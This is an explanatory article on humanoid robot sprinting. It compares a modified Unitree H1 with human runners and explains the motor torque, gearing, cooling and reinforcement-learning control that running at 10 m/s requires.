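With a human τ, the robot would run about as fast as a good club sprinter. The men Miyashiro and colleagues filmed had an average personal best of 11.08 seconds. In Maćkała, Fostiak and Kowalski's *Selected Determinants of Acceleration in the 100m Sprint* (2015), 11 competitive male sprinters averaged 10.96 seconds, and most would have finished just ahead of the robot. Eleven fit physical education students in the same study averaged 12.20 seconds, with a best of 11.80, and all would have finished behind the robot.

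If τ was 3 seconds, most of those students would have beaten the robot. Over 40 metres, it would have lost to a much wider range of people. Norway's male national-team table tennis players averaged 5.95 seconds in the tests Haugen and colleagues collected, more than half a second faster than the 6.6 seconds the robot would have taken. Over 100 metres, the robot would probably overtake them, because they were running at only about 8 m/s near the end of the 40 metres.

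Even a sedentary person with a top speed of 6.6 m/s and a τ of 1.2 seconds would lead the slow-starting robot for about the first 21 metres. The robot would finish far ahead, because the person needs at least 16.4 seconds. The equation leaves out fatigue, so the person's real time would be longer. Maćkała and colleagues cite research in which untrained runners could not hold their top speed beyond 40 to 50 metres.

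The modified H1 would have lost such a race over 100 metres only if it had accelerated very slowly. Assuming it sped up evenly and then held 10.1 m/s, it would have needed to take more than 65 metres to reach that speed. The published evidence doesn't rule this out, but it would be a strange way to run a 100-metre sprint test. These times all count from the first movement, whereas official race times also include the runner's reaction to the gun, usually 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

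### An ordinary person's physique

According to press reports, the modified H1 weighs 62 kilograms, about the same as the average adult. *The weight of nations* (Walpole et al., 2012) estimated that adults worldwide weighed 62.0 kilograms on average in 2005, with averages of 57.7 kilograms in Asia and 80.7 in North America.

The robot is slim for its reported height, though. A person 1.78 metres tall who weighs 62 kilograms has a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 19.6. Walpole and colleagues give average indexes of 22.9 for Japan and 28.7 for the United States. Someone of that height with the Japanese average would weigh about 73 kilograms.

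The robot's legs are also an ordinary length for a person. Miyashiro and colleagues measured leg length as thigh plus lower leg, as Unitree does for its 0.8-metre figure, and found an average of 0.81 metres in sprinters 1.75 metres tall. Their formula for estimating leg length from height gives 0.8 metres for a man about 1.72 metres tall. Other studies measure from the hip to the floor, including the foot, and Clark and Ryan use a standard proportion of 53 per cent of height. Applying that proportion to the robot's 0.8 metres would wrongly match its legs to those of someone 1.51 metres tall.

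Leg length was not significantly linked to speed among the 79 sprinters. They weighed 66.6 kilograms on average, so they were built much like the robot, and they ran almost as fast. A trained sprinter with a physique like the modified H1's could therefore reach 10 m/s.

The weight saved by leaving off the robot's head and hands makes little difference to the comparison with people. A person's head and neck make up roughly 8 per cent of body weight, and the two hands a little over 1 per cent. A person who weighed 62 kilograms without them would weigh about 68 kilograms with them, which is still an ordinary weight. With the same push from the legs, the extra 6 kilograms would lower acceleration by about a tenth. For a runner with a τ of 1.2 seconds, that would add roughly 0.1 seconds over 100 metres. A robot's head probably weighs less than a human one, so the saving was likely smaller for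 the modified H1.

The robot mostly gave up function. The modified H1 had no hands and may not have been able to see, whereas an ordinary person can still see and use their hands at the finish.

### Where a person still had the advantage

A flat, straight track suits a robot well. Robot builders consider sprinting the easy part of the problem, according to *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026). In April 2026, a person would have had a better chance of outrunning the robot on a course with corners.

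People run a little slower around a bend. In *Maximum velocity and leg-specific ground reaction force production change with radius*, nine athletes averaged 9.12 m/s on the straight, 8.75 m/s around a curve with a radius of 36.5 metres (about that of a standard running track), and 8.21 m/s around one with a radius of 17.2 metres.

Unitree's film shows the modified H1 running only on a straight, and even there it could not hold its line. An H1 won the 1,500 metres at the 2025 Games, so the standard robot could follow bends while averaging 3.8 m/s. But the sideways force needed in a bend grows with the square of speed, so it is seven times as large at 10.1 m/s as at 3.8 m/s. A robot that handles the slower turn may well fall in the faster one.

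People probably also had an advantage in stopping. Goto and colleagues gave their runners 10 to 30 metres on either side of the measured stretch to speed up and slow down, which was enough even for the sprinters. To stop from 10.1 m/s within 20 metres, a runner has to brake at about 2.6 m/s², a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, while staying upright. No report describes how the modified H1 stopped. Stopping was still a problem for faster robots in August, when one that beat Usain Bolt's time hit a wall at the end of its run. *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the wall was padded and that sparks flew from the robot's waist. *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (Smith, 2026) treats fast running and safe stopping as two separate problems.

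The evidence is weakest for running on uneven ground. An H1 ran on roads and through parks in the half-marathon test that same weekend, but more slowly and probably on paved surfaces. A person would probably have won on grass or gravel, though nobody appears to have staged such a race.

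## What does a robot's body need to run at 10 metres per second?

A runner's speed is its step length multiplied by its cadence, the number of steps per second counting both feet. A robot can reach 10 metres per second by taking four steps of 2.5 metres every second, or six steps of 1.67 metres. Its joint motors have to push hard against the ground to produce long steps and swing the legs fast to produce quick ones.

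### One step at 10 m/s

The foot lands ahead of the body and slows it slightly. Once the hip has passed over the foot, the leg pushes the body forward. At a steady speed, this push makes up for the braking and for air resistance. The foot then leaves the ground, and the whole robot is in the air for roughly a tenth of a second. The leg that has just pushed folds at the knee and swings forward while the other leg comes down to land.

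At a given speed, leg length largely determines how long the foot can stay on the ground. If the modified H1's 0.8-metre leg sweeps from 30 degrees in front of vertical to 30 degrees behind it, the hip moves forward 2 × 0.8 × sin 30° = 0.8 metres while the foot is down. At 10 m/s, that takes 0.08 seconds. The same sweep takes 0.16 seconds at 5 m/s, a speed the H1 first exceeded in 2025, according to Unitree's *招股说明书*, the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

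The 30-degree angle is an assumption, but it is close to what people do. In *‘Whip from the hip’*, Clark, Meng and Stearne (2020) used motion-capture cameras to record 40 runners at speeds from 3.1 to 10.0 m/s. While a foot was on the ground, the runners' thighs swept through an average of 56 degrees (0.97 radians), and their bodies moved forward by about one leg length.

The ground has to hold the robot up, but it can only push while a foot is touching it. Over a whole step, its upward push must balance the robot's weight, which gives

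average vertical force in contact = weight ÷ (cadence × contact time)

A 62-kilogram robot weighs about 608 newtons. The table shows the result for three assumed cadences, since Unitree has not published the real one.

| Cadence | Step length | Time in the air per step | Time to bring one leg forward | Average force in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps/s | 2.5 m | 0.17 s | 0.42 s | 1,900 N (3.1 × weight) |
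| 5 steps/s | 2.0 m | 0.12 s | 0.32 s | 1,520 N (2.5 × weight) |
| 6 steps/s | 1.67 m | 0.09 s | 0.25 s | 1,270 N (2.1 × weight) |

According to the trend lines that Clark and colleagues fitted to their runners' top speeds, a person running at 10 m/s takes about 4.8 steps per second and keeps each foot on the ground for 0.10 seconds. That person pushes with an average of 2.1 times body weight. At the same cadence, the robot would need 2.6 times its weight, because its shorter legs leave it less time on the ground. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Unitree's leg length of 0.8 metres covers only the thigh and lower leg. If the foot adds 8 centimetres, all the forces in the table fall by 9 per cent.

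The force starts at zero on landing and returns to zero at take-off, so its peak is higher than its average. If it rises and falls in the shape of half a sine wave, the peak is 1.57 times the average. At 5 steps per second, the peak is about 2,400 newtons, equal to the weight of 240 kilograms on one leg.

### Pushing harder or stepping faster

Researchers have argued for decades about which of the two matters more to human sprinters. For *Faster top running speeds are achieved with greater ground forces*, Weyand and colleagues (2000) had 33 people run as fast as they could on a treadmill that measured force. Their top speeds ranged from 6.2 to 11.1 m/s. The fastest runners pushed on the ground about 1.26 times as hard as the slowest, relative to body weight, but took about the same time to swing a leg forward.

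The researchers then had five people run on a sloping treadmill. Their top speed was 9.96 m/s downhill and 7.10 m/s uphill. The average force was 2.30 times body weight downhill and 1.76 times uphill, and the swing time again differed little. Weyand and colleagues concluded that people reach higher top speeds by pushing harder on the ground, not by swinging their legs faster.

But in a later study, *The biological limits to running speed are imposed from the ground up*, seven athletes pushed with 2.71 times body weight on average when hopping on one leg as fast as they could, compared with 2.08 when sprinting. Their legs were therefore strong enough to push harder than they did in a sprint. According to SMU, the university that publicised the study, the short time available for applying force limited their speed.

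Muscles need time to build up force, but Unitree states that its motor controllers adjust torque within milliseconds. A foot contact of 0.08 seconds is long enough for that, so the motors' maximum torque is more likely to limit the robot than the time they take to reach it.

Dorn, Schache and Pandy (2012), in *Muscular strategy shift in human running*, give stronger evidence that sprinting depends on moving the legs quickly. They measured nine experienced runners and used a computer model of the body to estimate the force in each muscle. Up to about 7 m/s, the runners sped up mainly by taking longer strides, and the calf muscles supplied most of the support. Between 7 m/s and a full sprint of about 9 m/s, stride length grew by only 3 per cent, while stride frequency rose by 25 per cent because the hip muscles swung the legs harder.

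The two explanations are partly compatible. Clark and colleagues found that faster runners swing their thighs through a larger arc, so a leg can move faster even if the swing takes as long. Runners whose thighs moved faster also brought their feet down faster, which helps produce a large force early in contact. This is a correlation, and the wide range of speeds and abilities in the group makes it look stronger. But *Pioneers and paradigms in sprint science* (Li, Xiao and Fan, 2026) also describes a shift in the field's focus from the size of the force to its timing and the motion that produces it.

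### Are the H1's motors strong enough?

The standard H1's knee motor can produce 360 newton-metres of torque. When the force acts at right angles to the lower leg, the motor can push with only 900 newtons at the end of the lower leg, well below the forces in the table. A nearly straight leg can support more because its structure carries most of the load, as a person's does when standing. With the knee bent by 40 degrees, it lies about 0.14 metres from the line between hip and foot, and the motor can support about 2,600 newtons.

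The hip motor has its hardest moment when the leg changes direction at the front or back of its swing. The torque it needs depends on the leg's moment of inertia, which measures how strongly the leg resists being turned faster or slower. If the leg swings back and forth like a pendulum, then

peak torque = moment of inertia × half the swing angle × (2π × strides per second)²

One stride is two steps. The next table assumes a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m², equivalent to 4 kilograms concentrated half a metre below the hip, and a total swing of 1.73 radians (99 degrees), which the trend line of Clark and colleagues gives for a person running at 10 m/s. The knee figures assume a 40-degree bend at peak force. The hip limit in the last row comes from *Unitree H1 Robotic Humanoid*, a product page by the reseller RoboStore.

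| | Knee, at peak force | Hip, reversing the leg |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps/s | 410 N·m | 140 N·m |
| 5 steps/s | 330 N·m | 210 N·m |
| 6 steps/s | 270 N·m | 310 N·m |
| Standard H1's limit | 360 N·m | 220 N·m |

The standard H1's knee is too weak at 4 steps per second, and its hip is too weak at 6. At 5 steps per second, close to a human sprinter's cadence, both joints stay just within their limits. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, and a straighter knee or a lighter leg would leave more margin. They also leave out the torque the hip needs to keep the upper body upright. Even so, they suggest that the standard motors would have had almost no margin at 10 m/s.

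A similar robot came close to its torque limits at a lower speed. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.8-metre humanoid from the Chinese company Noetix Robotics, with leg motors that produce up to 330 newton-metres. A 60-kilogram version ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s. The researchers measured the distance with a tape and timed the run from video frames. At the highest speed they tested on the physical robot, its hip and knee motors reached about 99 per cent of their torque limits and its ankle motors about 90 per cent. When the researchers relaxed these limits in simulation, the robot ran faster.

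The Noetix robot's result suggests that the table's estimates are too low, or that the robot's motors ran short of torque at high motor speeds rather than at the moments the table covers. Either way, the modified H1 probably needed stronger motors than the Noetix robot's to reach 10 m/s, unless its stride was much more efficient. This fits Zhou Di's comment to Hu about upgraded motors, though Unitree has not published their specifications.

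Stronger motors also add weight. The modified H1's extra 15 kilograms raise the force in every step by 32 per cent. A knee motor that produces 360 newton-metres would have to produce about 475 to support this weight as easily as before. For its timed sprint, Noetix instead cut its robot's weight from 70 to 60 kilograms and kept the same motors.

Running close to the limit also makes a robot easier to knock over. In simulation, Huang and colleagues gave their robot sudden pushes that changed its speed by 1 m/s. At 5.5 m/s it recovered every time. At 6.5 m/s it recovered from 56 per cent of backward pushes and 72 per cent of sideways ones, because its motors had little torque left for corrections.

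The ankle is the H1's weakest leg joint, and RoboStore lists its torque at 59 newton-metres. An ankle motor with that torque can support 2,400 newtons on the foot only if the force acts within about 2.5 centimetres of the joint. Human sprinters push off from the ball of the foot, more than 10 centimetres in front of the ankle, using the calf muscles that Dorn and colleagues found so important up to 7 m/s. A robot with the standard H1's ankles can't push off like that, so it has to get nearly all its force from the hip and knee.

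### Torque, speed and gears

A joint motor must also produce torque while it is turning. Its torque grows with the current in its windings, but as the motor turns, it generates a voltage that opposes the battery's. The faster it turns, the less voltage remains to drive the current, until the torque falls to zero at the no-load speed.

At 10 m/s, a 0.8-metre leg on the ground turns at about 12.5 radians per second, or two turns a second. The Noetix robot's leg motors have a no-load speed of 19.15 radians per second. If their torque falls in a straight line from its peak of 330 newton-metres at standstill to zero at the no-load speed, they can produce only about 115 newton-metres at 12.5 radians per second. Real joint motors often hold their full torque up to a certain speed, so the available torque is probably higher.

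Engineers can shift this balance by changing the gear ratio, the number of turns the motor makes for each turn of the joint. Raising the gear ratio multiplies the joint's torque and divides its speed by the same factor. The table applies the straight-line model to the Noetix motor at three gear ratios, ignoring friction.

| Gear ratio | Torque at standstill | No-load speed | Torque left at 12.5 rad/s |
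|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter lower | 250 N·m | 25.5 rad/s | 125 N·m |
| As built | 330 N·m | 19.15 rad/s | 115 N·m |
| A third higher | 440 N·m | 14.4 rad/s | 57 N·m |

The higher ratio would help the knee absorb a landing, but it would halve the hip's torque in the middle of the push. The lower ratio leaves slightly more torque at speed but makes the knee too weak for the landing. A designer can give each joint its own ratio, but each joint still has to handle both slow and fast movements.

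The best ratio also depends on what else the robot has to do. *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026) compares several movements of Unitree's smaller G1 in simulation. Fast walking required joint speeds up to 16.6 radians per second and torques up to 103 newton-metres. Climbing stairs required less speed, 14.3 radians per second, but slightly more torque, 109 newton-metres. Lifting is slower still and needs high torque. According to *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025), a 75-kilogram person who repeatedly lifts loads from floor to waist needs 225 to 255 newton-metres at the knee.

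Sprinting is distinctive because it requires high torque and high speed from the joints at once, which means high power. A joint that produces 200 newton-metres at 12.5 radians per second delivers 2,500 watts. For comparison, *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* gives 300 to 525 watts for the ankle and hip of a 75-kilogram person running at 2.5 to 3 m/s.

Gears also make the leg harder to speed up and slow down. The rotor, the spinning part of the motor, has to change speed with every swing of the leg, and the gears multiply its moment of inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio. A rotor of 0.0005 kg·m² behind a ratio of 10 adds 0.05 kg·m² to the leg. At a ratio of 20, it adds 0.2 kg·m², a fifth of the moment of inertia assumed for the whole leg.

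The rotor also makes landings harder on the gears. When the ground suddenly turns the joint, the rotor can't speed up immediately, and the gear teeth take the shock. Unitree uses planetary gears, in which several small gears circle a central one and share the load. It shapes their teeth to withstand the impacts of running. The prospectus also describes a newer gearbox with elastic rings that flex slightly on impact. It was still in trial production, and Unitree has not said whether the modified H1 had one.

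Electric motors have become standard in fast humanoids despite these limits. In 2024, New Atlas still contrasted the H1's motors with the hydraulic actuators of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, which were more powerful but bulkier, heavier and prone to leaks.

### Light feet and small arms

The fastest humanoids have come to look alike. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, says in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that they have very large hip and knee motors, light shins and feet, a lean upper body, and arms just big enough to help with balance.

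A heavy motor hardly affects the swing of the leg if it is mounted near the hip, because moment of inertia grows with the square of the distance from the joint. One kilogram at the foot, 0.8 metres from the hip, adds 0.64 kg·m². The same kilogram 0.2 metres below the hip adds 0.04 kg·m², a sixteenth as much.

Ding says the shins and feet are light because a runner loses energy each time a foot hits the ground. The loss from the foot itself is fairly small. At a running speed of 10 m/s, the ankle is moving down at about 2.7 m/s on landing, according to Clark and colleagues' trend line. *Horizontal Foot Speed During Submaximal and Maximal Running* reports that a runner's foot moves backwards relative to the body at about 0.7 times running speed when it lands, so at 10 m/s it is moving forwards over the ground at about 3 m/s. Stopping one kilogram with this combined downward and forward motion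 removes about 8 joules.

Swinging the foot takes more energy. The same study found that the foot's forward speed over the ground peaks at about twice the running speed. When a robot runs at 10 m/s, its foot therefore moves up to 10 m/s faster than its body. Speeding up one kilogram by that much takes 50 joules. The leg must then stop the foot and move it backwards for the landing, which takes another 25 joules or so. At 2.5 strides per second, an extra kilogram on each foot would require about 375 watts. The motors can recover only part of that energy when they brake the leg.

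The arms help keep the body from twisting. The legs turn the hips from side to side as they swing, and the arms swing the opposite way to balance this. Li and colleagues credit the biomechanist Richard Hinrichs with showing this in human runners. An arm without a hand is easier to swing but provides less counterweight.

Longer legs give a robot more time on the ground, and Honor, a Chinese phone maker, modelled the long legs of its humanoid Lightning on those of elite runners. But leg length explains only a small part of the recent increase in speed. The prototype that Unitree showed in August 2026 has 85-centimetre legs, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026). Those legs are 6 per cent longer than the modified H1's, while the prototype's top speed of 12.66 m/s is 25 per cent higher.

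Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) disagree that legs should be as light as possible, pointing out in *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* that cheetahs and greyhounds have fairly heavy legs. The researchers, from Zhejiang University and MirrorMe, built a 36-kilogram four-legged robot that reached 10.74 m/s outdoors. They calculate that at 10 m/s, reversing the thigh's swing takes about 250 newton-metres at the hip, 2.5 times what the motor can produce. The movement of the body and the other parts of the legs supplies the rest.

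The paper explains the effect with two pendulums hanging from a movable beam. Each pendulum pulls on the beam, and through it on the other pendulum. With the right timing, this lowers the peak torque that each pendulum's motor must supply. Heavier pendulums pull harder on the beam, so weight in the legs can be useful.

This may apply only partly to humanoids. In Tao and colleagues' equation, the effect disappears when two equal pendulums swing in exactly opposite directions, because their pulls on the beam cancel out. A running humanoid's legs swing in nearly opposite directions, whereas a four-legged robot can swing several legs the same way at once. The thigh and shin of a humanoid's leg can still assist each other's motion, but light shins and feet remain the safer choice for sprinting.

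### Why a sprint and a half-marathon have different limits

The modified H1's battery stores 0.863 kilowatt-hours, according to heise online. This is far more energy than a sprint needs, and the difficulty is delivering it fast enough.

Tao and colleagues multiplied the weight of various four-legged robots by their top speed and found that the result was usually 0.6 to 0.8 times the combined maximum power of their motors. For the modified H1, weight times speed is about 6.1 kilowatts, so if the same ratio holds for a humanoid, its motors can deliver roughly 8 to 10 kilowatts in total. At that power the battery would be empty after five to seven minutes, but a 13-second sprint would use at most 4 per cent of its charge.

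The motors do not all peak together, so the real demand is lower. But even a brief demand for 8 kilowatts would draw about 140 amperes from this battery. Such a current lowers the battery's voltage, which lowers the no-load speed of every motor. The robot may then lose torque just when its joints turn fastest. Unitree says it developed an energy management system to handle sudden current surges in its robots' martial arts show on Chinese television in February 2026. Whether the modified H1 had that system is unknown.

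In a long race, heat becomes the main problem. The heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the current, so doubling the torque produces about four times as much heat. A motor can withstand this for a few seconds because its metal takes time to warm up.

Suppose a joint motor weighs 1.9 kilograms, like the Unitree M107 in the standard H1, and produces 500 watts of heat during a 13-second sprint. If each kilogram takes about 500 joules to warm by one degree, the motor warms by only 7 °C on average, though its windings get hotter than that. In a half-marathon, the same motor might produce only 100 watts of heat. But without cooling, that would be enough to warm it by more than 300 °C in 50 minutes, so it would fail long before the finish.

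Ding makes the same distinction in Scientific American, saying that motors were already good enough for short runs but that over long distances "the cooling is the bottleneck." Honor solved this with a liquid cooling system, adapted from its smartphones, in Lightning, the robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The liquid circulates past the motors and carries their heat away. Water works well because a given volume absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree it warms. A flow of one litre per minute that warms by 10 °C removes about 700 watts of heat.

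Unitree lists several cooling methods, including fans, air channels inside the joints and a small water system that uses a sponge and a "phase change", presumably evaporation. Evaporating just 100 grams of water absorbs about 230 kilojoules, three quarters of the heat in the half-marathon example.

Battery capacity also matters in a long race. To run for 50 minutes on an H1-sized battery, a robot can use only about 1 kilowatt on average, including power for its computer and any cooling pump. A sprinter can use several times as much power and needs no pump or coolant, which would only add weight.

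## How is a humanoid robot controlled at sprinting speed?

An onboard program called the policy turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program earns rewards for behaviour that meets a goal. The trials take place in a physics simulation because a real robot would break before it had fallen often enough to learn to run. Engineers then load the policy onto the physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

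### Cassie's five kilometres

The method's first well-known outdoor run was in 2021, by Cassie, the two-legged robot that set the 100-metre record a year later. *Bipedal robot developed at Oregon State learns to run* (Lundeberg, 2021) reports that Cassie covered 5 kilometres on Oregon State University's campus in just over 53 minutes. According to the university, Cassie was the first two-legged robot to use machine learning to run outdoors.

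Cassie averaged only about 1.6 metres per second over the 5K. According to Futurism's *experimental robot runs 5k*, the time included about 6.5 minutes of resets after falls. Cassie fell once when its computer overheated and again when its operators told it to turn too fast. So people steered the robot while the policy controlled its legs. Crowe (2021), in *Watch a Cassie bipedal robot complete a 5K*, also noted that a person seemed to be controlling it.

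Jonathan Hurst, who co-created Cassie, told Scientific American that few people noticed the run at the time. He guessed that "maybe there were only six people in the robotics community" who were amazed that reinforcement learning could control a robot. His collaborator Alan Fern sees no scientific advance since then in the basic principles of robot walking, and credits the speed of the 2026 robots to engineering and investment.

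Published papers partly support Fern. Cassie's 100-metre policy and the fast humanoid policies of 2026 were trained with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017. The rewards and motor models used with it have changed much more.

### Training in simulation

Training starts with a simulated copy of the robot that has the same masses, joints and motors. Huang and colleagues ran 4,096 copies on each of eight graphics cards, or 32,768 at once, to train the policy for their 1.8-metre Noetix robot, which averaged 7.14 m/s over 100 metres. Each copy runs for up to 20 seconds and then restarts. At first the policy's commands are close to random, so the robots fall over almost immediately.

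After every command, the simulation calculates a reward. A simple reward for running could look like this:

r = w₁ · exp(−(v − v\*)² / σ²) + w₂ · u − w₃ · Σ|τⱼ · ωⱼ| − w₄ · L

- r is the reward for one command.
- v is the robot's forward speed and v\* the target speed, both in metres per second.
- σ sets how much error in speed the reward tolerates.
- u measures how upright the torso is, from 1 when it is vertical down to 0 when it lies flat.
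- τⱼ is the torque at joint j and ωⱼ the speed at which the joint turns. Their product is the joint's mechanical power, and Σ adds this up over all the joints.
- L is the total amount by which joints have gone past their permitted range.
- w₁ to w₄ are weights that the engineers choose.

The first term is largest when the robot runs at exactly the target speed. With σ = 0.5 m/s, the value Huang and colleagues use, an error of 0.5 m/s reduces the term to 37 per cent of its maximum and an error of 1 m/s to 2 per cent. Their full reward has more than 20 terms. Matching the target speed has a weight of 5, and keeping the torso upright has a weight of 1. Other terms penalise sliding feet, feet less than 20 centimetres apart and abrupt changes in the commands.

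Choosing the weights is hard because the terms can conflict. *GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards that steady a walking robot may suppress running. For example, a penalty for having both feet off the ground would discourage running.

PPO then uses the rewards to change the policy. A second program, the critic, predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. PPO makes a command more likely in similar situations if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. With a typical setting, changing a command's probability by more than 20 per cent in one update doesn't further improve the score that PPO optimizes, which limits the damage a lucky batch of trials can do to a good policy.

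A later reward counts for less because its value is multiplied by 0.99 for each command that passes before it arrives. At 50 commands a second, a reward that arrives half a second later counts for 78 per cent of its value. A step that gains speed but makes the robot fall half a second later therefore scores badly.

Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, trained a policy for Unitree's smaller G1 robot. Each update used 24 commands from each of 4,096 simulated robots, a total of 33 minutes of simulated running. Huang and colleagues' training took 10,000 updates and about 15 hours. If they also collected 24 commands per robot for each update, their policy trained on about five years of simulated running.

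A reward for speed alone often produces an ugly gait, with flailing arms and a rigid torso, so many teams also use recordings of human runners in training. Another program, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the recordings from the simulated motion, and the policy earns extra reward when the two are hard to tell apart. Inami and colleagues recorded seven 50-metre sprints by two people. Policies trained without these recordings pushed the simulated hip motors to their torque limit, a problem that the human-like gait reduced.

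Human recordings help less at the highest speeds. Huang and colleagues found that their robot's gait at those speeds differed from the recordings. It held its body lower and exaggerated its arm swings, which made the most of the hardware. To address the shortage of suitable recordings, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPRINT*, broke five motion sequences into their basic frequencies. They used these to generate joint movements for speeds beyond those in the recordings, and report a peak speed of 6 m/s with the G1.

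### From the policy to the motors

Huang and colleagues' policy receives 63 numbers at a time, including the commanded speed and turning rate, the torso's tilt and rotation, the angle and speed of each of the 17 joints, and the policy's previous output. The policy also keeps the last ten sets of these numbers, which cover 0.2 seconds.

The robot's actual forward speed is missing from this list. The sensors don't measure it directly, and in simulation only the critic receives it. This may explain why the robot averaged 7.14 m/s when commanded to run at 7.0 m/s.

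The policy usually outputs a target angle for each joint. For example, in *Let Humanoids Hike! Integrative Skill Development on Complex Trails* (2025), a simulation study that includes the H1, the policy outputs ten, one for each leg joint.

A faster program, the joint loop, converts each target angle into torque:

τ = Kp · (q\* − q) − Kd · ω

Here q\* is the target angle, q the joint's actual angle and ω its turning speed. The stiffness Kp pulls the joint towards the target like a spring, and the damping Kd slows it so that it doesn't overshoot. Suppose Kp is 100 newton-metres per radian, Kd is 3, and the joint is 0.5 radians short of its target while turning towards it at 5 radians per second. The torque is then 100 × 0.5 − 3 × 5 = 35 newton-metres.

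At 50 commands a second, a robot running at 10 m/s travels 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 metres between commands. The table shows the same calculation for the control rates of four robots, none of which has run that fast. Each foot is assumed to stay on the ground for 0.08 seconds, the estimate for the modified H1's leg length. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) describes the last robot.

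| Robot | Policy commands per second | Distance between commands at 10 m/s | Commands per foot contact | Joint loop updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie | 40 | 0.25 m | 3.2 | 2,000 |
| Noetix robot | 50 | 0.20 m | 4 | unpublished |
| G1 (Inami and colleagues) | 50 | 0.20 m | 4 | 1,000 |
| Tiangong 2.0 Pro | 100 | 0.10 m | 8 | 500 |

The policy sends only about four commands per contact, so it can't respond to the first instant of a landing, and the joint loop has to absorb the impact. If the impact bends the knee past its target angle, the loop raises the torque within a millisecond or two, before the next command arrives. Zhou Di may have meant a loop of this kind when he told Hu that "millisecond-level" balance control had kept the modified H1 upright.

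Inami and colleagues made the knee and hip springs very soft, with a knee stiffness of about 15 newton-metres per radian. To get 60 newton-metres from the knee spring, the policy would have to set a target 4 radians (229 degrees) away from the knee's actual angle. Their policy therefore also outputs torques for the hips and knees, which the joint loop adds to the torques from the springs.

### Why the real robot is slower than the simulated one

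Cassie's 100-metre policy ran stably at 5 m/s in simulation but not on the real robot, according to *Optimizing Bipedal Locomotion for The 100m Dash With Comparison to Human Running* (Crowley, Dao and colleagues, 2025). The team set the target to 4 m/s for the record attempts. *FORGE* (2026) describes a humanoid that ran at 4.0 m/s in simulation and at about 2.8 m/s on hardware. Running at 4.0 m/s on hardware would have come close to the motors' limits.

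Small errors in a simulation matter more as speed rises. A 20-millisecond delay between a sensor reading and the motor's response takes up 5 per cent of a foot contact at 2 m/s and 25 per cent at 10 m/s. At the higher speed, the robot moves 20 centimetres during that delay.

The foot is also more likely to slip if the leg lands at a large angle. If the force runs straight along a leg that is 30 degrees from vertical, the horizontal force is 58 per cent of the vertical force. The foot slips unless the coefficient of friction, the largest ratio of horizontal to vertical force that the surface can hold, is at least 0.58. A policy trained in a simulation with too much grip would learn steps that fail on a real track.

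The motors are probably the largest source of error, since a sprint needs nearly all their torque, and the torque they can produce falls as they turn faster. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to command impossible motions if the simulation allows full torque at every speed.

The obvious remedy is to measure the real motors and put their limits into the simulator. *Booster Lab* (2026) did this for the Booster T1, a humanoid with a knee torque of 60 newton-metres, by recording how its motors' torque changes with speed. *OmniXtreme* (2026) goes further by lowering the torque limit continuously as a joint speeds up and then subtracting friction losses. A simulated robot trained this way cannot use more torque than the real motor can produce.

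Researchers who buy a robot often can't measure its torque directly. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes a method that uses recorded joint movements instead, adjusting a simulated motor until the same commands produce the recorded motion. Some teams train a neural network to imitate the motor. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026), which studies four-legged robots, criticises this approach for blending several physical effects into one black box, and uses a simple physical model of the motor's limits at high speed.

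Some differences between the simulation and the real robot always remain, so engineers also vary the simulation at random. Inami and colleagues gave their simulated robots different masses (up to 20 per cent above or below the real one), motor strengths and ground friction. They also reduced the motors' torque during a run to imitate heating, by up to 39 per cent, a figure they assumed rather than measured. Huang and colleagues delayed the motors' response by up to 20 milliseconds and pushed each robot every 5 to 10 seconds. A policy that can run with all these variations is more likely to work on the real robot.

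Too much variation probably makes the robot slower, because a policy that also has to work with weak motors and a slippery track can't rely on the full strength of good motors. For a record attempt on a known track, accurate measurements should therefore help more than wide variation.

The third remedy is to start with a low target speed and raise it in stages as the robot improves. If the target is 10 m/s from the outset, a robot earns practically nothing from the speed term whether it stands still or walks slowly, so the policy has no indication that walking is progress. Inami and colleagues' sprint policy reached a target of 6.2 m/s this way. Huang and colleagues stopped raising the target at 5.5 m/s, but their policy could still follow a command of 6.5 m/s in simulation. They also started a fifth of the simulated runs from a pose in the human recordings, so that the policy practised fast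 running from the beginning.

Lin and colleagues build on an existing walking policy. They run its internal clock at several rates, blend the resulting movements, and train a second policy to correct the remaining errors.

### What has worked on real robots

Huang and colleagues' Noetix robot is the best documented example of a full-size humanoid running fast, and it is the only full-size robot in the table.

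| Robot | Speed on the real robot | What went wrong or set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix robot (Huang and colleagues) | 7.14 m/s, average over 100 m | hip and knee motors at about 99% of their torque limits |
| G1 (Wei and colleagues) | 6 m/s, peak | recordings of fast human-like motion were scarce |
| G1 (Inami and colleagues) | 4.1 m/s, average over 100 m | motor heat, and a fall in a 400 m race |
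| Cassie (Crowley and colleagues) | 4.1 m/s, average over 100 m | falls in two early attempts |

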